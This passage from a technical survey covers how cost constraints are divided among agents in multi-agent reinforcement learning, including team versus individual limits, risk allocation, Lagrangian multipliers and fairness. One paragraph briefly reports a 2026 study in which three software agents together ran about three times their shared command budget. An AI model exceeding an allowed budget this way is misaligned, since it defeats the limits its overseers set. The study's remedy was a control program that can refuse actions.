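A team limit has the opposite risk, because it places no ceiling on any single agent. *DeCOM*, which Yang, Ding and colleagues (2021) introduced and Yang, Jin and colleagues (2023) published at the AAAI conference, limits the team's average cost:

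(1/N) Σ J_C^i(π) ≤ D

With N agents and an average cost limit of D, one agent may incur a cost of up to ND if the others incur none. In one test task, three treasure hunters and a bank share an average limit of 0.6 on time in a dangerous region, so a single hunter could incur up to 2.4, four times the average limit.

DeCOM's training does nothing to prevent one agent from taking most of the risk. Each agent has a base policy, which proposes an action to earn reward, and a second policy, which adjusts that action to reduce violations. The second policy trains on the amount by which the team's average cost exceeds the limit D. Once the average is within D, no agent has to change to satisfy the constraint. In the treasure task, DeCOM met all three of its danger limits, but the results give only averages, so they don't show whether one hunter took most of the risk.

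Yang and colleagues treat unfairness as a separate cost with its own limit. In a second treasure task, this cost was the largest difference in distance travelled between any two agents, and the limit was 0. No method came close to meeting it. DeCOM's cost was 8.11, compared with 8.91 for agents without any constraint.

In a simulation of 500 ride-hailing vehicles in Chengdu, the unfairness cost was the squared gap between a driver's income and the average. DeCOM reduced it from 74.57 to 62.99, which the paper describes as meeting the limit, although the limit was 60. A limit on the average squared gap also protects individual drivers only weakly. If the other 499 gaps are close to zero, one driver's gap can be about 22 times as large as it could be if all 500 were equal.

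Whether a high cost is a burden depends on the task. In the energy example, the building with the highest cost is also the most comfortable, while a hunter with a high cost is the one in danger. In both cases, a designer can keep the team limit and add an individual ceiling above the equal share. If the three buildings share 12 kWh and none may use more than 7, the best policy gives them 7, 2 and 3 kWh. The total reward is 47, which is 3 points below the best possible, compared with 12 points below under equal limits of 4 kWh.

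## When every agent keeps its limit and the team breaks its own

When a team's cost is the sum of its agents' costs, individual limits that add up to the team's budget keep the team within that budget. But many team costs are not sums. For example, the excess over a power cap depends on when the buildings draw power, and a mission may fail if any one robot fails. With such costs, every agent can stay within its own limit while the team exceeds its budget.

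### Which cost the multiplier responds to

Two details of a method reveal whether it divides the constraint or only the learning signal. One is the cost that updates the multiplier during training, and the other is the cost that the designer compares with the limit at the end. If both are the undivided team cost, the constraint is still collective, however unevenly the agents are charged, and apportioning changes only what they learn. If the designer compares each agent's apportioned cost with that agent's own limit, the constraint has become distributive. The two updates look very similar:

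collective: λ ← max(0, λ + β (J_C − d))

distributive: λ_i ← max(0, λ_i + β (J_i − d_i))

Here J_i is the expected total of agent i's apportioned costs.

Suppose the three-building district has an expected cost of 6 a day, exactly its budget, and a rule assigns 3 of it to A, 2 to B and 1 to C. A multiplier shared by all three buildings stays the same. With a separate limit of 2 for each building, A's multiplier rises and C's falls, so training pushes A to save power and lets C use more, even though the district already meets its budget.

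Agents can have separate multipliers and still share a constraint. In the CityLearn experiment of Cao and colleagues, one baseline gave each building its own multiplier, but all three multipliers responded to the district's cost, so the constraint was collective. In the coordination-graph method of Amaya-Corredor and colleagues, each agent updates a multiplier from its own collisions, but the algorithm then averages the multipliers. Amaya-Corredor and colleagues warn that without such a step, agents that each optimise their own Lagrangian may together break a global constraint.

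Separate limits can also be equivalent to a single team limit. If every agent is assigned a cost of c/N and a limit of d/N, each agent's condition is J_C/N ≤ d/N, which simplifies to the team's condition, J_C ≤ d.

SafeDiSTL has both kinds of constraint when the robots have individual limits in addition to the payload's. Zheng and colleagues update each robot's multiplier from that robot's average shortfall, not from an average over the team. With a team average, a robot 10 cm too close to a wall and a robot with room to spare would both be assigned a shortfall of 5 cm.

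Problems arise when training and evaluation use different costs. If training adjusts the multipliers using each agent's separate limit but the results table lists the team cost, a low figure shows that the team stayed within its budget in those runs, although training did not enforce that budget. If the table lists only each agent's average cost, readers may not be able to tell whether the team met its limit.

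### What separate limits need

Separate limits guarantee the team's limit if three inequalities hold:

J_C ≤ Σ J_i (the agents' costs cover the team cost)

J_i ≤ d_i for every agent i (every agent keeps its limit)

Σ d_i ≤ d (the limits fit within the budget)

Together they give J_C ≤ d. A cost-conserving rule, whose charges add up to the team cost, satisfies the coverage condition, so it is safe to use with limits that add up to d. However, separate limits can rule out good policies, as they did in the energy example.

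The agents' limits can add up to more than the team's budget for ordinary reasons. Five agents with limits of 10 fit a budget of 50, but if a sixth joins with the same limit, the team's total cost may reach 60. A designer may also give every agent the whole budget as its limit. This is harmless when all agents receive the same team cost, as in the walking benchmark, but when each agent has a separate cost, n agents can together incur n times the budget.

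Scaling mistakes are easier to miss. With three agents and a team cost of 6, SafeDiSTL's scaled charges might be 9, 6 and 3. To hold the team cost to 6, the agents' limits on these charges should average 6. Limits of 2 would make the constraint three times too strict. If the charges were left unscaled at 3, 2 and 1, limits of 6 would let the team cost reach 18.

### Harm that no agent's cost records

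The agents' costs may also add up to less than the team cost. When both pumps run at the tank, each has a marginal cost of zero and so stays within any limit. The same happens when three cars block a junction that any one of them would have blocked alone. A limit on marginal costs is therefore weakest where the harm has the most causes. Shapley shares avoid this gap as long as the default actions have zero cost.

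Learned charges that pass a check on the training data can still fail later. For the bridge that collapses under three robots, the fit with individual terms matched the average cost exactly while the robots rarely crossed. If they then learn to cross together at every step, the fit predicts almost none of the cost. Limits on the predicted costs would do little to prevent this change, which is most likely when crossing earns reward.

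### Averages that hold while peaks coincide

An agent's own cost may measure something different from the team's. Suppose each of the three buildings has a 3.3 kW limit on its average draw, and each draws 6 kW for eight hours a day and 1.5 kW for the other sixteen. Each building averages 3 kW, and the district averages 9 kW, below the 10 kW cap.

| Timing of the peaks | District's draw | Excess over the cap per day |
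|---|---|---|
| Each building has its own eight hours | 9 kW all day | 0 kWh |
| All three have the same eight hours | 18 kW for 8 hours, 4.5 kW for 16 | 64 kWh |

Each building has the same average draw, highest draw and number of hours at each level in both rows, so any limit on these quantities that forbids the dangerous schedule also forbids the harmless one. The schedules differ only in timing, and buildings in one district are likely to peak together because they share the same weather.

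The taxonomy by de Nijs and colleagues separates instantaneous constraints, which apply at each moment, from constraints on a budget over time. The cap is instantaneous, so separate limits can guarantee it only if they hold in every hour. A constant limit of 3.3 kW per building would work, but it would forbid the 6 kW peaks. Limits of 6, 2 and 2 kW that rotate every eight hours would allow the staggered schedule if the designer knows in advance when each building needs its peak.

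Limiting total energy use is a poor substitute for limiting use above the district's cap, because the savings may come when the district is already below the cap, as most did in CityLearn.

### When separate conditions lose nothing

Some team requirements divide exactly. Zhang, So and colleagues (2025), in *Solving Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control with Distributed Epigraph Form MARL*, define a team as safe when every agent is safe at every step. Each agent i has a function h_i of its own observation that is positive when the agent is in danger, and the team's function is the largest of these:

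h = max_i h_i

The worst violation over time is then

max_t max_i h_i = max_i max_t h_i

because the order of two maximums does not matter. Each agent can predict its own worst future violation, and the team is safe exactly when none of these predictions is positive (assuming they are accurate).

This works because every danger appears in at least one agent's own observation. If two drones fly too close, both can detect it. But in the district, a building that reads only its own meter can't detect that the total has passed 10 kW. If every building could read the district's meter, they would all have the same condition, the collective constraint.

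The equivalence also depends on allowing no violations. Ordinary Lagrangian training handles this badly because the multiplier can never fall when the budget is zero. Zhang and colleagues therefore use a different method, Def-MARL. It sets a ceiling z on the task cost (which is minimised here instead of maximising reward) and trains the policies to minimise whichever is larger, the worst violation or the amount by which the task cost exceeds z. It then searches for the lowest ceiling at which neither is positive. Training is more stable because z is subtracted from the task cost and never multiplies a gradient. In tests, small quadcopters completed two joint tasks with a safety rate of 100 per cent.

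### Many small risks

Once agents may fail occasionally, their risks add up. Suppose each of ten robots has at most a 1 per cent chance of breaking its safety rule during a mission, and the mission fails if any robot does. The team's risk depends on how the failures are related:

| How the failures are related | Team's risk |
|---|---|
| All robots fail together, for example when they lose a shared signal | 1% |
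| The failures are independent | 1 − 0.99^10 = 9.6% |
| No two robots ever fail in the same mission | 10% |

The last row is the worst case, by a rule called the union bound:

P(at least one agent fails) ≤ P(agent 1 fails) + … + P(agent n fails)

The rule holds however the failures are related. It provides the missing condition on coverage, since the agents' risks always add up to at least the team's risk. In the example, the team can exceed its limit because the ten agents' limits of 1 per cent add up to 10 per cent. Limits of 0.1 per cent each would guarantee that the team fails in at most 1 per cent of missions.

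The tighter limits reduce reward somewhat. If a robot's distance from a wall is normally distributed, a risk of 1 per cent requires an average clearance of 2.3 standard deviations. A risk of 0.1 per cent requires 3.1, about a third more, and 0.01 per cent, the share for a team of a hundred, requires 3.7. The clearance grows slowly as the limit tightens, but a narrow corridor may not have the extra room.

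If the robots fail independently, the union bound is only slightly stricter than necessary, because each of the ten could have a risk of 0.1005 per cent instead of 0.1. If they always fail together, each could have a risk of 1 per cent, so the bound is ten times too strict.

Small limits are also harder to verify. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that a risk is below 1 per cent takes about 300 missions without a failure, while showing that it is below 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000. A designer who can observe the whole team therefore needs far fewer missions to test the team's limit directly than to test ten separate limits.

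### Dividing the risk unequally

The limits don't have to be equal. *Efficient Motion Planning Algorithm for Stochastic Dynamic Systems* (Ono and Williams, 2008) calls the choice of limits risk allocation. It divides the risk of one vehicle's mission among time steps, but the union bound applies to agents in the same way. Its example is a racing driver who wants a low chance of hitting a wall anywhere on the course. Driving close to the wall saves time at a corner but hardly any on a straight, so a good driver takes most of the permitted risk at the corners.

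Their algorithm starts by giving each step an equal share of the risk and plans the best path under those shares. Where the path stays further from danger than a step's share requires, the algorithm takes back part of the unused risk, gives it to the steps where the limit constrains the path, and plans again. The plan never gets worse between rounds, but the algorithm may not find the best possible division.

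Ono and Williams tested this on an underwater vehicle that should stay as close to the seafloor as possible, with at most a 5 per cent chance of hitting it over 20 steps:

| Method | Measured risk | Average altitude (lower is better) | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ellipsoidal relaxation | below 0.001% | 99.3 | 1.9 s |
| Risk allocation | 3.7% | 55.2 | 4.1 s |
| Particle control | 8.5% | 51.1 | 481.2 s |

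Particle control doesn't divide the risk of the whole mission, but it estimated that risk from only 20 samples and exceeded the limit. Ellipsoidal relaxation is an older way to divide the risk, and Ono and Williams attribute its poor result to giving every step the same amount.

That probably overstates the disadvantage of equal shares. Under the union bound, each of the 20 steps would be allowed a 0.25 per cent risk, so a path that touched its safety margin even once would carry about that much risk. The measured risk was at least 250 times smaller, so the older method was far more cautious than equal division requires. A run with fixed equal shares under the union bound would have isolated the benefit of unequal ones.

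A designer can also avoid choosing shares in advance. The expected number of failures is the sum of the individual risks, so it is never smaller than the chance of at least one failure. In later work at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, Ono limits this expected number, applies a single multiplier to it, and tests the method on path planning and simulated landings on Mars and the Moon. For a team, the same step replaces the requirement that no agent fail with a limit on the sum of the agents' risks, and the shared multiplier then determines which agents take the risk.

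The union bound suits requirements that fail when any one agent fails. It is far too cautious for a shared resource, where one agent's high use does no harm while others use little. Suppose 100 heat pumps each draw 1 kW half the time, independently. Strict individual limits must allow each pump 1 kW, so the line must carry 100 kW. By Hoeffding's inequality, a 66 kW line is overloaded at most 1 per cent of the time. An exact calculation shows that 62 kW is enough for the same 1 per cent limit, so Hoeffding's inequality also overestimates the capacity needed, though by much less.

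In their 2017 work on such bounds, de Nijs and colleagues add an algorithm that gradually relaxes the bound until the risk reaches the permitted level. On a toy problem built to be hard, their policies beat the best fixed allocation by an arbitrarily large margin. All of this depends on the agents being independent, but a cold spell may make all 100 heat pumps run at once.

### When one agent fails

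The remaining condition is that every agent keeps its limit. An agent may be unable to if a valve sticks or its policy is poorly trained. The consequences depend on the kind of constraint.

Suppose the three buildings share an energy budget of 12 kWh a day and each uses 4. Building A's valve then sticks, and A uses 6 whatever its controller does.

| Constraint | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
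| Collective, 12 kWh for the team | 6 | 3 | 3 | 12 |
| Distributive, 4 kWh for each building | 6 | 4 | 4 | 14 |

Under the collective constraint, the common multiplier rises until B and C have saved the 2 kWh that A wastes. With separate limits, only A's multiplier rises, and A can't respond. B and C are within their limits, so they have no incentive to save more.

The learning signal determines how B and C divide the 2 kWh they give up. If they lose comfort at the same rate and have equal responsibility shares, each gives up 1 kWh. If B's share is twice C's, B gives up 1.33 kWh and C gives up 0.67 kWh. Apportioning therefore still matters under a collective constraint, but it affects only who compensates and by how much.

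B and C can compensate for A only up to a point. If A used 13 kWh, the district would exceed its budget even with B and C shut down completely. The multiplier would keep rising, and B and C would lose all their comfort without bringing the district within budget.

It also works only while something in the system can still change. Most policies are fixed after training, and a fixed policy can't react to a valve that sticks a year later unless its observations reveal the problem. Amaya-Corredor and colleagues' method for buildings can still react because its multipliers keep adjusting. De Nijs and Stuckey's conditional replanning can also react, because a new plan can account for what the failing agent has already used.

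*Global Coherence* (2026) describes a team of three software agents, a planner, an executor and a verifier, that share a budget of 20 commands. Each agent had good reasons for the commands it ran, but the team used about three times its budget. Showing the agents the running total did not fix this. The paper's remedy is a control program that tracks the remaining budget and can refuse an action.

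A designer who wants separate limits and protection against a failure can hold some of the budget in reserve. If any one building might use 6 kWh, the other two may use only 3 each. Nobody knows in advance which building will fail, so all three need a limit of 3 kWh. On a normal day, the district then uses 9 of its 12 kWh.

### Who should take up the slack

Philosophers have debated the same choice for people. In *Partial Compliance Theory*, Kugelberg and Stemplowska discuss a case by Peter Singer in which ten children are drowning and ten adults stand on the shore. Each adult should save one child, but nine walk away. In *Taking up the slack?*, Miller (2013) asks what justice requires of those who have done their share of a common task when others have not. One of his examples is national fishing quotas that would protect the stock if every country kept to its own.

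According to Kugelberg and Stemplowska, Miller holds that those who comply should not have to bear the extra burden, because the responsibility stays with those who shirked. Separate limits follow the same principle. One reply is to divide the duty again whenever someone leaves, so that if five of the ten adults leave, each of the others should save two children. A common multiplier does something similar with a budget.

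Finley (2023), in *Slack Taking and Burden Dumping*, accepts that the extra burden is unfair but blames the people who created it. The remaining rescuers must take up at least some of the slack, and they then have a complaint against those who left. This separates who must act now from who is at fault. A designer can do the same by training on a collective constraint while recording each agent's own cost, so that A's owner pays for the energy B and C had to save.

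The analogy is limited because nobody has shirked when a valve sticks. Fairness becomes an issue when the agents have different owners. L. Jonathan Cohen worried that people who expect others to make up the difference will be tempted to do less. The owner of building A could likewise remove the penalty from its controller and stay comfortable at the neighbours' expense. Finley argues that such an owner would still be in the wrong, but takes no position on whether the temptation is real.

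Separate limits remove that temptation and have practical advantages too. Each building can check its limit with its own meter, without a network or anyone else's data. When a limit is broken, it is clear which agent broke it. A building that keeps its limit also doesn't have to give up power when a neighbour breaks theirs, which may matter a great deal if the building is a hospital. These advantages are strongest when a small excess does little harm. If the excess causes a blackout, B and C lose power too, even though they kept to their limits.

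### Four checks

A few measurements can show what kind of constraint a trained system has and how well it works.

**Comparing the team cost with the summed charges can show what separate limits would miss.** If two pumps overflow the tank together in 200 steps and one pump does so alone in another 100, the team cost is 300 but the marginal costs add up to 100. Separate limits on the marginal costs would therefore miss two thirds of the harm. The comparison should cover individual events as well as totals, because errors can cancel. In a task with 100 two-robot collisions and 100 two-pump overflows, the team cost is 200, and the marginal costs also add up to 200 because they count every collision twice and omit every overflow. Repeating the comparison with the final policies is also worthwhile, given how the fitted cost of the bridge went wrong.

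To test whether agents are trained under a collective constraint or separate limits, the designer can replace one agent's policy with a fixed, high-cost one and continue training the others. Under a collective constraint, the others' costs should fall and the team cost should return towards the budget. With separate limits, the others should behave much as before. The test works only if the team was already close to its budget, because a team with plenty of slack can absorb the extra cost without adjusting. The other agents may also react directly to the fixed agent's behaviour, for example by moving out of its way. A second run with the multiplier held constant shows how much of the response comes from such direct reactions.

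**Joint success should be measured in each episode.** If each of three agents keeps its limit in 90 per cent of episodes, those rates show only that all three do so together in 70 to 90 per cent. In Zheng and colleagues' tests with one obstacle, MAPPO-Lagrangian's robots delivered the package in 33.9 per cent of episodes and kept it clear of the obstacle in 33.4 per cent. If these outcomes were unrelated, both would happen in about 11 per cent of episodes, but they did so in 7.0 per cent. In the navigation task, SafeDiSTL's joint success rate was somewhat higher than the same calculation predicts.

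Because an average budget permits some bad episodes, the results should also include the share of episodes above the limit.

To test a method that keeps the team limit, the designer can compare it with a version that gives every agent the same charge and is otherwise unchanged. Any difference in the results then comes from the apportioning. For a method with separate limits, the equal version charges every agent c/N against a limit of d/N, which restores the collective constraint. The comparison then shows the combined effect of the separate limits and their charges. In both cases, the two versions need the same networks, critics and cost function, and equally careful tuning of the multiplier, which strongly affected Zheng and colleagues' equal-weight results.
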